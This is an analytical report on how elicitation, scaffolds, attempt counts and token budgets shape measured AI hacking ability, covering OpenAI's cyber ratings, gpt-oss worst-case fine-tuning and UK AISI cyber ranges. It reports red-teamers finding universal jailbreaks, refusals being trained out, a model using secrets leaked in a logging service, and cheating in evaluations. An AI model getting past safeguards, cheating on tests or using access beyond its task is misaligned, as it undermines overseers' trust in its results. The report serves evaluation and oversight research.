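The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o's results in the two set-ups. The model solved 43 puzzles in the original set-up with ten attempts at each, and 79 in the improved one with only five, a rise of 42 percentage points. The help from o1-preview added only two puzzles. GPT-4o also did worse than the older GPT-4 in the original set-up, so a tester relying on that set-up would have concluded that OpenAI's models were becoming less capable at hacking.

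No single improvement was responsible. When Turtayev and colleagues took their changes away one at a time, they lost between three and eight puzzles.

The 95 per cent may be slightly inflated, because the team refined its scaffold over several weeks on the same puzzles it used for the final score. There was also some contamination. When the researchers told the model to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those puzzles looked easy enough to answer directly. They thought that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started ahead of Gemini. Contamination would raise GPT-4o's score in both set-ups, so it weakens the comparison with Gemini more than the comparison between GPT-4o's own two scores.

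### Better set-ups compared with better models

METR's 2024 work gives mixed support to the claim that differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, cites it as evidence for that claim. METR gave agents built on OpenAI's models 195 moderately easy tasks, mostly in computing, research and estimation, with only two from hacking. The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5 per cent. The June 2023 version completed 30 per cent in an equally simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

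OpenAI's own training raised scores by about 26 points, roughly what METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. Elicitation therefore did as much as a new model only if the developer's training counts as elicitation. A finished model tested just before release has already had that training, so the 8 points are the better guide to what more work on the scaffold would add.

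| Test | Better set-up, same model | Stronger model, same set-up |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows, one attempt | GPT-4 Turbo: 0.02 to 0.71 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo: 0.01 to 0.02 with Meta's prompt, 0.04 to 0.71 with Naptime |
| InterCode-CTF, 85 puzzles | GPT-4o: 43 solved in ten attempts, then 79 in five | GPT-4o to o1-preview: 26 to 49, one attempt, original set-up |
| 195 mixed tasks | GPT-4, June 2023: 30% to 38% | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4: about 26 points, most elaborate set-up |

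The first row shows why the two kinds of gain are hard to separate. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Naptime, it scored 0.67 higher. Weak elicitation had hidden most of the progress between the models, so a developer watching for the next jump in ability could have missed it.

Different starting points probably explain much of the difference between METR's 8-point gain and Palisade's 42-point gain. Meta's prompt had left no room for reasoning, and InterCode's original set-up stopped the model after ten actions. METR's simplest scaffold already let the model run commands until it had used 500,000 tokens, by which point more tokens no longer helped. Removing a handicap raised scores much more than improving a set-up that already worked. It was also easy to introduce a handicap by accident. METR tried two popular open-source agents with the same model,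 and both did noticeably worse than its simplest scaffold.

Despite this result, METR expected substantial room for improvement. It could only train GPT-4 further through OpenAI's public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. Most of its tasks were also ordinary, and the developer's training may have brought out less of a model's ability in dangerous fields than in ordinary ones.

More recent comparisons also find that scores can rise above what a competent set-up achieves. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports results for one model in four scaffolds on 33 tasks from Cybench, a harder CTF benchmark. The best scaffold solved 15 tasks, the four solved 17 between them, and a system in which they shared findings solved 19. A tester who used only the best scaffold would therefore have recorded a score 12 percentage points below that of the combined system,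 although some of the difference may come from the additional attempts.

It is not clear whether elicitation matters less as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) sets out to test this on a benchmark for AI assistants, and predicts smaller gaps between scaffolds for the newest models than for mid-tier ones. It also cites a large gap for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 33 per cent of a set of software repair tasks with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high elicitation. Naptime's results on buffer overflows went against the prediction, with the stronger models gaining the most. Both patterns could hold at different levels of ability, because tools don't help a model that can't use them, and a model that already solves nearly everything has little left to gain. The models in between are the hardest to judge in a release decision, and a model close to a threshold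 may well be one of them.

### What $36 of computing gained

An attacker can keep improving a model after the tester has stopped. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a model with eight hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of less than $36. The Princeton-led team used one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and allowed no help from human experts or stronger models.

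An attacker could use that budget to make more attempts, allow longer runs, or have the model revise its instructions after a failure. The attacker could also prepare the model in advance by training it on its own successes or having it redesign its scaffold. On 36 InterCode puzzles the team had set aside for the final test, the model's average success rate was 58 per cent with a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised this by more than 40 per cent, to at least 81 per cent, or about eight more puzzles. Revising the instructions after each failure raised the success rate more than simply trying again.

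Much of the measured gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. Wei and colleagues used a statistic called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has solved a task in c of n runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task that the model solved in 3 of 12 runs, pass@1 is 25 per cent and pass@5 is 84 per cent. Testers have used very different values of k. Wei and colleagues list 3 attempts for the paper that introduced Cybench, 10 for a joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone comparing their headline scores might mistake a difference in attempts for a difference in ability.

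Wei and colleagues argue that testers should assess attacks on a live target separately from attacks on an offline copy, because failed attempts can make a live target harder to attack, while attacks on an offline copy can start afresh each time. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the model beforehand. In the experiments, this was possible but used more of the computing budget. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs raised its score on puzzles it had not practised, but too much of this training made its attempts more alike, so making several attempts helped less.

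The experiment used simple methods and high-school puzzles, so it doesn't show how much a skilled attacker would gain on a real network. Whatever that gain is, Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, then publish evidence that it has. OpenAI's promise to use the "best available scaffolds" would be much easier to check if it included a curve showing the score levelling off.

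### Training gpt-oss to estimate the worst case

Under its own rules, OpenAI should include further training in its tests of any model whose weights it plans to publish. It did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

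One biology test shows what a developer can miss by testing only the version it plans to release. On long written questions about making a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

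The results for hacking were very different. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and tested it on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below the High threshold. The researchers also ran five cyber ranges, four of them easy by OpenAI's standards. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them without hints. Several other elicitation methods each added no more than four percentage points.

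OpenAI's starting point helps explain why this return seems surprisingly poor next to what the Princeton team achieved for $36. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to use tools. Most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI's baseline CTF scores also allowed 12 attempts, so they already included much of what had helped in the Princeton experiment. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some code, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

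OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the further-trained model did not reach High in biology or hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports this conclusion and a second one, that the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI then released the weights.

The finding on hacking was well supported by the standards of the time, because a model that can't finish an easy range is unlikely to automate an attack on a hardened network. It was weaker on the other route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data included no real zero-days and that their scaffolds were basic. The ranges also couldn't show whether the extra training affected performance in long attacks, because every model scored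 zero before and after it.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. OpenAI followed five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether to release the weights.

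METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't disclose them. Outsiders could therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, and that OpenAI had placed o3 below High, but they couldn't check how close either model came to the threshold. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text before publication. METR said that this had not changed its conclusions, although it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

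### Why an error with open weights is permanent

If OpenAI finds that it underestimated a model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw access. It can't do either for gpt-oss, because other people have copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible and argues that this makes every precaution before release more important.

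A finding that an open-weight model is below a threshold also has to hold for longer. A model that was truly below the threshold at release can cross it a year later because somebody has built a better scaffold. The developer could detect the change by testing again but couldn't reverse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for developers to assess the range of modified versions that may follow a release, and treats worst-case testing with further training as necessary.

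According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss appeared to be the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such tests before release. Misusers may need far less money than OpenAI assumed. The same paper says some attacks on a model's safeguards cost tens of dollars and take a few minutes.

OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little in biology has some merit, since withholding it would have left the existing open models available. Wallace and colleagues compared their further-trained model with rivals that had no such training, which if anything overstated the danger that gpt-oss added. But they also warned that a series of small improvements could bring open models to High or Critical without any single release standing out. A developer that looks only at the difference from existing models could approve every release in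 such a series.

### Old models and weak set-ups in academic papers

Developers test their newest models, but academic papers often describe much older ones, and the papers' conclusions can circulate as evidence about AI in general. The *Frontier Lag* audit, first posted in May 2026 and later revised, covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest one available to the public at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150.

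Across the 12,668 scorable papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In early 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, released in 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the testing took place. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in only 18 per cent of the full texts they could analyse, and otherwise assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, it was 3.52. They found a gap under every assumption they tried, but it may be only a third of the headline figure.

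The audit's evidence of weak elicitation is less direct. Only 21 per cent of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on, and about 6 per cent of those on models able to use tools said whether the model had any. A paper that doesn't mention tools may still have used them, so these figures show poor reporting but not how good the testing was. In an illustration from the audit, a score of 80.8 per cent on software repair tasks falls to 9.9 per cent through nine successive downgrades. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the illustration can't separate the effect of elicitation from that of the model.

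Gringras and Salahshoor are concerned that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole, when the researchers had tested particular models with particular settings. They ask researchers to report at least the exact model version, the scope of the claim and whether reasoning was on, which they estimate would take about two sentences in most papers. They didn't rerun any of the tests or claim that a newer model would have reversed any particular result, and hacking was not one of the fields they chose.

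## OpenAI's High cyber rating and the end of its capture-the-flag test

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag (CTF) test. Three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model trained for programming, scored 76 per cent. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported both scores and said the company was now planning as though each new model could reach High, the lower of its two cyber thresholds. Yet OpenAI rated neither GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nor its successor High, and by April 2026 the test had become too easy for the company's best model.

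### Three tests for three skills

OpenAI describes its tests in system cards, the reports it publishes when it releases models. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI used three tests to look for these skills.

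An in-house expert at OpenAI selected publicly available CTF puzzles that needed professional-level skill. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran it 16 times on each puzzle and reported pass@12, which estimates how likely the model is to solve a puzzle at least once in 12 tries. A puzzle solved in just one of the 16 runs therefore counts as 75 per cent solved.

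OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications, without giving the model the application's source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test focused on consistency, measured by how often the model succeeded on a single attempt.

The third test was an internal cyber range with several scenarios. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. This rule is generous, because a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of trials has a 56 per cent chance of passing. Like AISI's range, this one lacked active defences.

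### Why 76 per cent was not High

OpenAI considered strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on the CTF test and on CVE-Bench, where it scored 80 per cent. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes would rule out large-scale hacking, but its explanation did not include a passing score for either test. A higher CTF score would still not have shown that the model had reached High, because the puzzles have pre-planned solutions and test skills in isolation.

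Requiring a model to pass every test makes false negatives more likely. If a model that had reached High passed each test nine times out of ten, independently, it would pass all three only 73 per cent of the time. The requirement also fits awkwardly with the Preparedness Framework, under which automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws is enough for High. A model could be excellent at that and still fail the range because it was bad at moving through a network. OpenAI justifies the requirement by saying that past incidents of both kinds needed all three skills, but people using such a model could supply the missing skill themselves.

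The result also depended on elicitation. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can hold at once, and it let the model use up to ten context windows. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, had too little time to make full use of compaction and found no improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

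Irregular and OpenAI used different challenges, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, anyone relying on the outside test alone would have missed the improvement that made OpenAI change its plans. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating but asked for harder tests and for enough elicitation in outside testing.

A month later, OpenAI reached the same decision about GPT-5.2-Codex. The model had the best CTF score so far, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), but the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership judged it too inconsistent for a High rating.

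### GPT-5.3-Codex: High because OpenAI could not rule it out

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and for the first time treated a model as High for hacking. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI could no longer rule that out, however, because the model had passed all of the company's "canary thresholds", scores meant to give early warning.

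| Model | CTF test | CVE-Bench | Internal range, 15 scenarios | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 27% | | | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 76% | 80% | 60% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Above 76% | 87% | 53% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 80% | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) | Passed the canary threshold | Below GPT-5.3-Codex | 73% | High |
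| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Saturated | Slightly above earlier models | 93% | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 96.7% on a harder set | Slightly above earlier models | Not listed | High |

GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had surprisingly similar scores, given that OpenAI rated only the latter High. Their CTF results matched. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference between 87 and 90 per cent is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The cyber range showed a clearer improvement, from 8 scenarios to 12. But OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, and a test that a model can pass with one success in 16 trials is a poor measure of consistency.

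OpenAI had also changed the range. In December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9 of 11 scenarios, or 82 per cent. OpenAI then added four scenarios, the model failed all of them, and its score fell to 60 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the original 11, just one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

OpenAI's logs were more persuasive than the percentages. Earlier models had completed one of the new scenarios only when testers gave them key technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex completed it without them. It also found secrets in a logging service that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used them to complete two scenarios. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model solved one of the two in the intended way and failed the other.

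Outside testers had mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't complete any of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new things after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. A test with a smaller token or time budget would have missed those later findings.

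OpenAI kept the precautionary approach for its next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and treated it as High because it too passed the canary thresholds. But it did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and the range.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework sets for large-scale internal use. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the release. California's SB 53, which makes breaching such a framework punishable, had taken effect in January.

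OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

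Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, and a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had itself written in the system card that the model's performance on the range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

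OpenAI applied opposite standards of proof to hacking and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as possibly High at hacking because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because proxy tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

OpenAI's better defence is that the danger also requires a model inclined to sabotage research or escape, and its internal monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little inclination to do either. But the monitoring did not work in real time, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

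The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the framework's wording in a future version, but the 2025 text is still in force. For Astra, released in September, OpenAI accepted that the framework required safeguards for internal use. It cited both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy, consistent with the reading it had defended in February.

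### How the test became useless

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had saturated the capture-the-flag test, and didn't run it on the related GPT-5.5 Pro. By July, OpenAI had assembled 63 harder puzzles, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them even with a lot of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol saturated the new set with a score of 96.7 per cent, reported in the same system card that introduced the set. Choosing puzzles that an old model fails leaves room for a better model to score higher, but it doesn't make the puzzles as hard as the attacks that a model rated High could carry out.

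OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) announced that the company had retired the CTF test and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. OpenAI also retired VulnLMP, which it had used to help rule out a Critical rating for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. VulnLMP let a model spend days looking for flaws in real, widely used software and trying to exploit them. Both models had found credible leads but no complete exploit. OpenAI didn't call this test saturated, but said it was replacing VulnLMP with newer automated tests and expert-led assessments.

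| Replacement | Source | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Public | Develop exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine |
| ExploitBench, internal version | OpenAI | The same for flaws disclosed from June to August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff |
| ExploitGym | Public | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Public | Find 183 flaws in older versions of JavaScript engines |
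| SRE-Bench | Public | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break 22 targets modelled on components of OpenAI's internal systems, nearly all through zero-days |
| Expert-led assessments | OpenAI and Irregular | Find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, including a browser and an operating system |

These tests are much harder than the old puzzles, but three of them start from known flaws, and Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which is public. None of the six automated tests involves attacking a whole network, which OpenAI's own range had covered. Irregular's scenarios now provide more of that testing. The strongest evidence about zero-days in hardened systems comes from the expert-led assessments, which are slow and cover few targets.

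The CTF test's failure was hard to avoid. Models have to be able to pass an early-warning test before they become dangerous, or the warning comes too late. But once they pass, the test can't distinguish a model that has just reached the warning level from one far beyond the real threshold. OpenAI then needed a harder test that only a High model would pass, and VulnLMP came closest. In February, OpenAI had based the High rating on canary thresholds and its own judgement, but by April it regarded the VulnLMP results as important evidence that GPT-5.5 was High.

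### What the precaution gained and cost

OpenAI had good reason not to wait for proof that a model was High before adding safeguards, because safeguards take months to build and models were improving fast enough to cross the threshold in that time. Less than three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex release, Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks to hacking at scale by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. This is close to the definition of High, though Irregular still saw limits on what the model could do in the real world. The finding doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but the safeguards were already in use when Irregular made it.

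Before the release, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that reliably defeat those safeguards, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these findings, partly because it could still detect and ban users who got past the safeguards.

The safeguards inconvenienced legitimate users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors reroute high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, and it let security professionals verify their identity to keep full access. But it had tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37 per cent of the user prompts and 24 per cent of the model responses that the monitor flagged belonged to the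 restricted categories. OpenAI noted that false alarms also add to its reviewers' work and can delay the detection of real attackers.

The rating also became less informative. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, GPT-5.4 Thinking completed 5 of 11, and GPT-5.5 completed 7 of 11, yet all three are rated High. The rating alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has demonstrated the ability or merely failed to rule it out. Publishing that distinction and the canary scores alongside the rating would take OpenAI little effort and let outsiders check more of its reasoning.

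Precaution doesn't protect against a weak test. OpenAI assumed a model was below High until it had passed all three canary thresholds, so poor elicitation on any one of them could still have kept a model with High capability from being rated High. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had chosen the cautious rating. If OpenAI had decided on the same evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was still too inconsistent for High, the disputed safeguards would not have applied.

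## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

OpenAI chose the tests behind its High ratings and stopped using them when they became too easy for its models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a partial check, because it tests models from several developers on networks it designed itself. In April 2026 it reported that a model had finished one of these networks for the first time. By December, two models had broken into a far better protected network in every run they completed.

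### Two networks with planted weaknesses

AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and later with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 hosts on four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

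AISI's experts planted a chain of weaknesses in both networks and left out defenders, so nobody responds if a model's attack is easy to detect. They score a run by how many steps the model completes, and count a network as solved only if the model reaches the end of the chain.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in that range's ordinary office IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

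The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives that result as 3 of 10. It also reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, in May, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners and, according to The Decoder, also gave them the newer checkpoint. AISI's April result therefore described an earlier version than the one the partners ended up using. A release gate based on that result would need a rule for when a new checkpoint requires a new test, because the model's name did not change with the checkpoint.

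AISI also has a suite of about 95 narrow tasks, self-contained puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The top tier usually requires more than ten years of human experience, and no model could complete any of its tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later figures of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score fell by about 4 points between the two reports, more than the 2.8 points separating it from GPT-5.5 in the second, so these results are weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the stronger of the two.

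Some successes may also be the result of cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is a bigger problem for a puzzle with a hidden answer than for a 32-step attack, where a model would have to cheat on many steps to finish.

### Three out of ten and two out of ten

It is tempting to read 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 as a ranking, with Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are far too few for that. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed result:

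(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Range | Model | Solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
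| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the first two rows overlap almost completely. If both models had a true success rate of 25 per cent, their scores would still differ in about four out of five such comparisons. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 30 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one, testers would need about 290 runs of each model. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so at that price the comparison would cost about $25,000 per model. A developer could easily afford this before a major release, but it would rarely be worth the money, because both models can take over the network and an attacker who can try several times will not care much which succeeds slightly more often.

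Even the increase from 3 to 6 solves is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Two equally capable versions, each with a true success rate of 45 per cent, would differ by at least three solves about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI treated the improvement as real.

Step counts help because they use more of the information in each run than a count of solves does. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones three times and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but a gap like that could arise by chance. If two equally able models made ten attempts each and had three solves between them, all three would go to the same model about 21 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview also completed six more steps on average, which is additional evidence that it was better. Step counts have a weakness too, since a model that gets stuck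 on one early step can lose many points for later steps it never got to try.

A developer should therefore be careful about a rule such as "hold the model back if it solves the range at least three times in ten". A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fall below that threshold 38 per cent of the time. A rule triggered by a single verified solve would miss the same model less than 3 per cent of the time. It would also hold back more models that succeed only rarely, which a developer should want if attackers can keep trying.

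### How much the token budget matters

No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no solves for any model, including Mythos Preview. More runs at that budget would only have made the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion that no model could finish it.

AISI gave models different token budgets in its range tests. It ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens and five with up to 100 million, while GPT-5.3-Codex had ten runs at the lower limit and five at the higher one. The older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were limited to 10 million. AISI found that models completed more steps as their budgets grew. Mythos Preview was still improving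 at 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps is a lower bound on what it could complete, even in the same scaffold.

Models began to benefit from much larger budgets only fairly recently. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, so a bigger budget mostly prolonged their failed attempts. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular compared models from before November 2025 with ones released that month. AISI gave the models up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. The newer models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the budget typical in the field. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

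AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, reaching 50 per cent would take roughly 650 million tokens. A test with a small budget can therefore miss a large part of a model's ability, but each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

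At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because there are many tasks and each is repeated several times. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure starts out high, because cheap runs rarely succeed, then falls as the budget per run grows. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that gives the lowest figure is sensible for estimating what an attack costs, but a test used to decide on release may need a larger one. A state or a well-funded criminal group might pay well above the most economical price to attack a valuable target.

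AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why low token budgets understate models' abilities most on long tasks. AISI compared the time skilled humans needed for 289 hacking and software engineering tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Models need millions of tokens for tasks that take people an hour, and can need billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore lets a model finish short tasks but cuts it off on long ones, which most resemble real attacks.

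More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Hacking gives unusually good feedback of this kind, so a low budget is probably a more serious mistake in a hacking test than in many others. Newer models did better overall than their predecessors, but worse on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

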